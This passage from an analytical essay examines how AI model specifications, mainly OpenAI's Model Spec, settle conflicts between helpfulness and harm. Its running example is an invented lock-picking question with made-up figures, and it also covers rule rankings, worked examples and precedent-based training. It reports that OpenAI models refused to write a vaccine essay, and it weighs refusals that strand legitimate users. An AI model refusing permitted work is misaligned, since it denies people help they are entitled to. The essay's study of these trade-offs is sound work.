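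Rules about harm depend on such comparisons too. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warns that an assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", for example by providing instructions for self-harm. Whether following an instruction causes harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. The user might have given up, asked another assistant, or found the same information with a search engine.

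A specification could settle this by stating which comparison to make. For example, it could require an assistant to give any information that is generally easy to find online. The assistant would then compare its response with search results, which it can check.

Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant how to open one model of door lock without the key. Nearly all of them have locked themselves out, but 100 are burglars. Every step is already online, spread over a dozen hobbyists' pages. If the assistant answers, 60 of the burglars get into someone's house. If it refuses, most of them lose patience with the hobbyists' pages, and only 15 get in. The table applies the principle "do not add to the harm that criminals can do" to these invented figures.

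| Compared with | What the answer adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Information already online | Nothing, since every step is public | Answer |
| What users would do after a refusal | 45 burglaries | Refuse |

The principle and the facts are the same in both rows, but the verdicts are opposite. The second comparison is a better measure of harm, because the harm lies in the burglaries, not in the novelty of the information. But it is harder to apply, because it depends on what users would do after a refusal, which the assistant can't observe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, her intentions or what she will do with an answer.

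The second comparison also depends on what other companies do. If a rival assistant answers the question, the burglars can go there after a refusal, and 60 of them get in anyway. The first assistant's answer then adds nothing, so it may answer, and by the same reasoning so may the rival. Both are in the position of Schmidtz's fisherman, who can't save the reef by holding back because someone else will pour in the bleach. Together, the two answers lead to 45 more burglaries than if both assistants refused, although neither adds any by itself. As with the boaters who let people drown, this baseline permits more when other companies are more careless.

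Judging a refusal also requires a baseline. A refusal leaves 9,900 people standing outside their own homes. They have lost nothing compared with a world without AI assistants, and the Supreme Court reasoned the same way about abortion funding in *Harris*. But they are worse off than if nobody had worried about burglars and the assistant had answered. A developer could weigh their inconvenience against the burglaries and decide that the assistant should answer, but she would first have to know whether to count 45 burglaries or none.

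A good experiment on this would give models one rule and one response, and change only the comparison. One group of judges could compare the response with a refusal, and another with the results of a search. This would mirror McCaffery and Baron's experiment, in which the tax bills stayed the same and only the standard household changed.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in which they changed the permitted answers but kept the baseline the same. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, that earlier researchers had taken from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles. They asked 24 models to choose between pairs of these values, and between two actions in moral dilemmas that put the same values in conflict. They then ranked each model's values by its stated preferences and by its choices in the dilemmas.

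A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about values in general. When models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

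The last result doesn't mean that the models' values had changed, because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and many models gave so many of them that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The experiment does show that a model may pick a side when forced to without having a settled preference, so a developer who sees only the forced choices could wrongly conclude that the model holds a firm principle.

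### Ranks and examples

OpenAI's Model Spec resolves conflicts mainly through a "chain of command", which assigns every principle and instruction a level of authority and gives precedence to the higher level. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the assistant should refuse because no user can override the safety rule against it. If she asks the assistant to mock her, it should comply because the default against abuse has less authority than a user's instruction.

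Ranking rules by level gives a definite answer whenever the levels differ, but it can't resolve the cases VeriSpec found, which all involve two rules of the same level. None of the confirmed conflicts occurred at the highest level, which contains 190 of the 405 rules. OpenAI could put all 405 rules in a single order with no ties, but it would then have to decide in advance whether working code always matters more than leaving a user's text alone, when the better answer probably depends on the code.

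A ranking also has to influence what models do. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model a ranking of its own stated values and then presented the dilemmas again. The models' choices did not reliably become more consistent with their rankings, and the Claude models' choices became less consistent. Those rankings covered 16 values, whereas OpenAI ranks sources of instructions and trains its models on the result, so its chain of command may well work better. But a ranking doesn't supply a baseline, so even a safety rule at the highest level forbids different answers about the lock depending on what we compare them with.

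OpenAI uses worked examples to show how a principle applies near a difficult boundary. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, and the non-compliant one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. An example like this can determine which baseline applies without stating it. If the Model Spec included the question about the lock and an approved answer, that answer would show how a model should respond to questions about locks, whichever comparison OpenAI had in mind.

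It is harder to tell which other requests an example covers. Zhang and colleagues report that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. They think this contradicts the tobacco example, because both requests concern a public dispute about health. But a tobacco company's business plan can be entirely accurate, and it is hard to see how that essay could be. Readers will apply the example to the essay if they think it is about not moralising, but not if they think it is about lawful business.

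When the rules are ambiguous, OpenAI wants people to consult the preamble to the Model Spec, which lists the company's goals. Two of these are to empower users and to prevent serious harm. Those goals conflict in the case of the lock, so consulting the preamble doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

### Precedents for models

OpenAI compares the Model Spec with a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle those it misses. Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington, funded by OpenAI, that would give models a collection of such rulings. The researchers began with real questions, many from an online forum for legal advice. They showed legal experts several responses to each question and asked which they preferred and what facts would change their minds. The experts mentioned facts such as the user's location and whether children were involved. An AI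 model then wrote new versions of each question that differed in one of these facts, and members of the public judged the responses.

The idea is that a model would learn what "fair" means from many decided cases, instead of relying on whatever the word meant in its original training data. When Caputo wrote the essay in 2024, the team had not yet trained a model this way, so this was a proposal and not a tested remedy. (He has since begun working with them.)

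The method could help show which baseline people use. The researchers could write versions of the lock question in which the instructions are on one well-known page, on a dozen obscure ones, or nowhere, and others in which a rival assistant does or doesn't answer. If people's verdicts changed with where the instructions were available but not with whether the rival answered, they would be comparing the answer with public information and ignoring what competitors do.

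However, this works only if someone thinks of varying those facts. Caputo draws on Sunstein, who argued that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others. A collection of cases doesn't show a model which similarities matter. In the Washington project, experts choose which ones matter. People often adopt a baseline without noticing, so the experts may well leave it off their list. Caputo would prefer that the public choose principles and an AI model generate a wide range of cases from them, without experts deciding in advance what to vary.

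He also hopes that people with different principles will often agree about particular cases, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. One person might let the assistant answer the lock question because the steps are public, and another because most users are honest. But if someone asks about a lock whose weakness nobody has published, the first person will probably want the assistant to refuse, while the second may not. Their earlier agreement doesn't show which of them a model should follow.

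### Leaving rules open

On some matters, OpenAI's Model Spec gives the model considerations to balance instead of a rule. For example, an assistant acting on a user's behalf should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, but it should also finish the job quickly and well. OpenAI expects such judgment to matter more as its systems become more autonomous.

The best argument for leaving rules open comes from Hart, who thought that some discretion was desirable as well as unavoidable. If the people who write a rule fix every detail in advance, they also fix the verdict in cases they would have decided differently once they saw them. One example is a default of giving information that is easy to find online. This was a fairly clear standard when people used search engines, but once they ask AI assistants instead, whether information is easy to find depends partly on what assistants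 will say. A model could adjust to this only if it applied the default according to its purpose and not just its wording.

Caputo recounts an extreme version of this approach, an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model recognised harmful responses better than one trained on human feedback. But more specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular kinds of behaviour, and they warned that the AI system would have to interpret the general principle itself. Its interpretation presumably depends on the text it learned from, and would vary with the language and period of that text.

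OpenAI objects to relying on judgment alone because a model can be intelligent without knowing which trade-offs to make. A more capable model might estimate the number of burglaries more accurately, but it couldn't determine from that estimate whether to compare its answer with a refusal or with a search. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company would also have nothing specific to dispute. OpenAI adds that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models become more capable and more widely used.

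This is a good argument for writing down the comparisons that people already know they disagree about. It is weaker for cases nobody has foreseen, where a fixed baseline might be no better than a guess. In those cases, a developer could leave the choice to the model but require its output to include the comparison it used. Someone who disagreed could then at least dispute the comparison, provided the model had actually relied on it.
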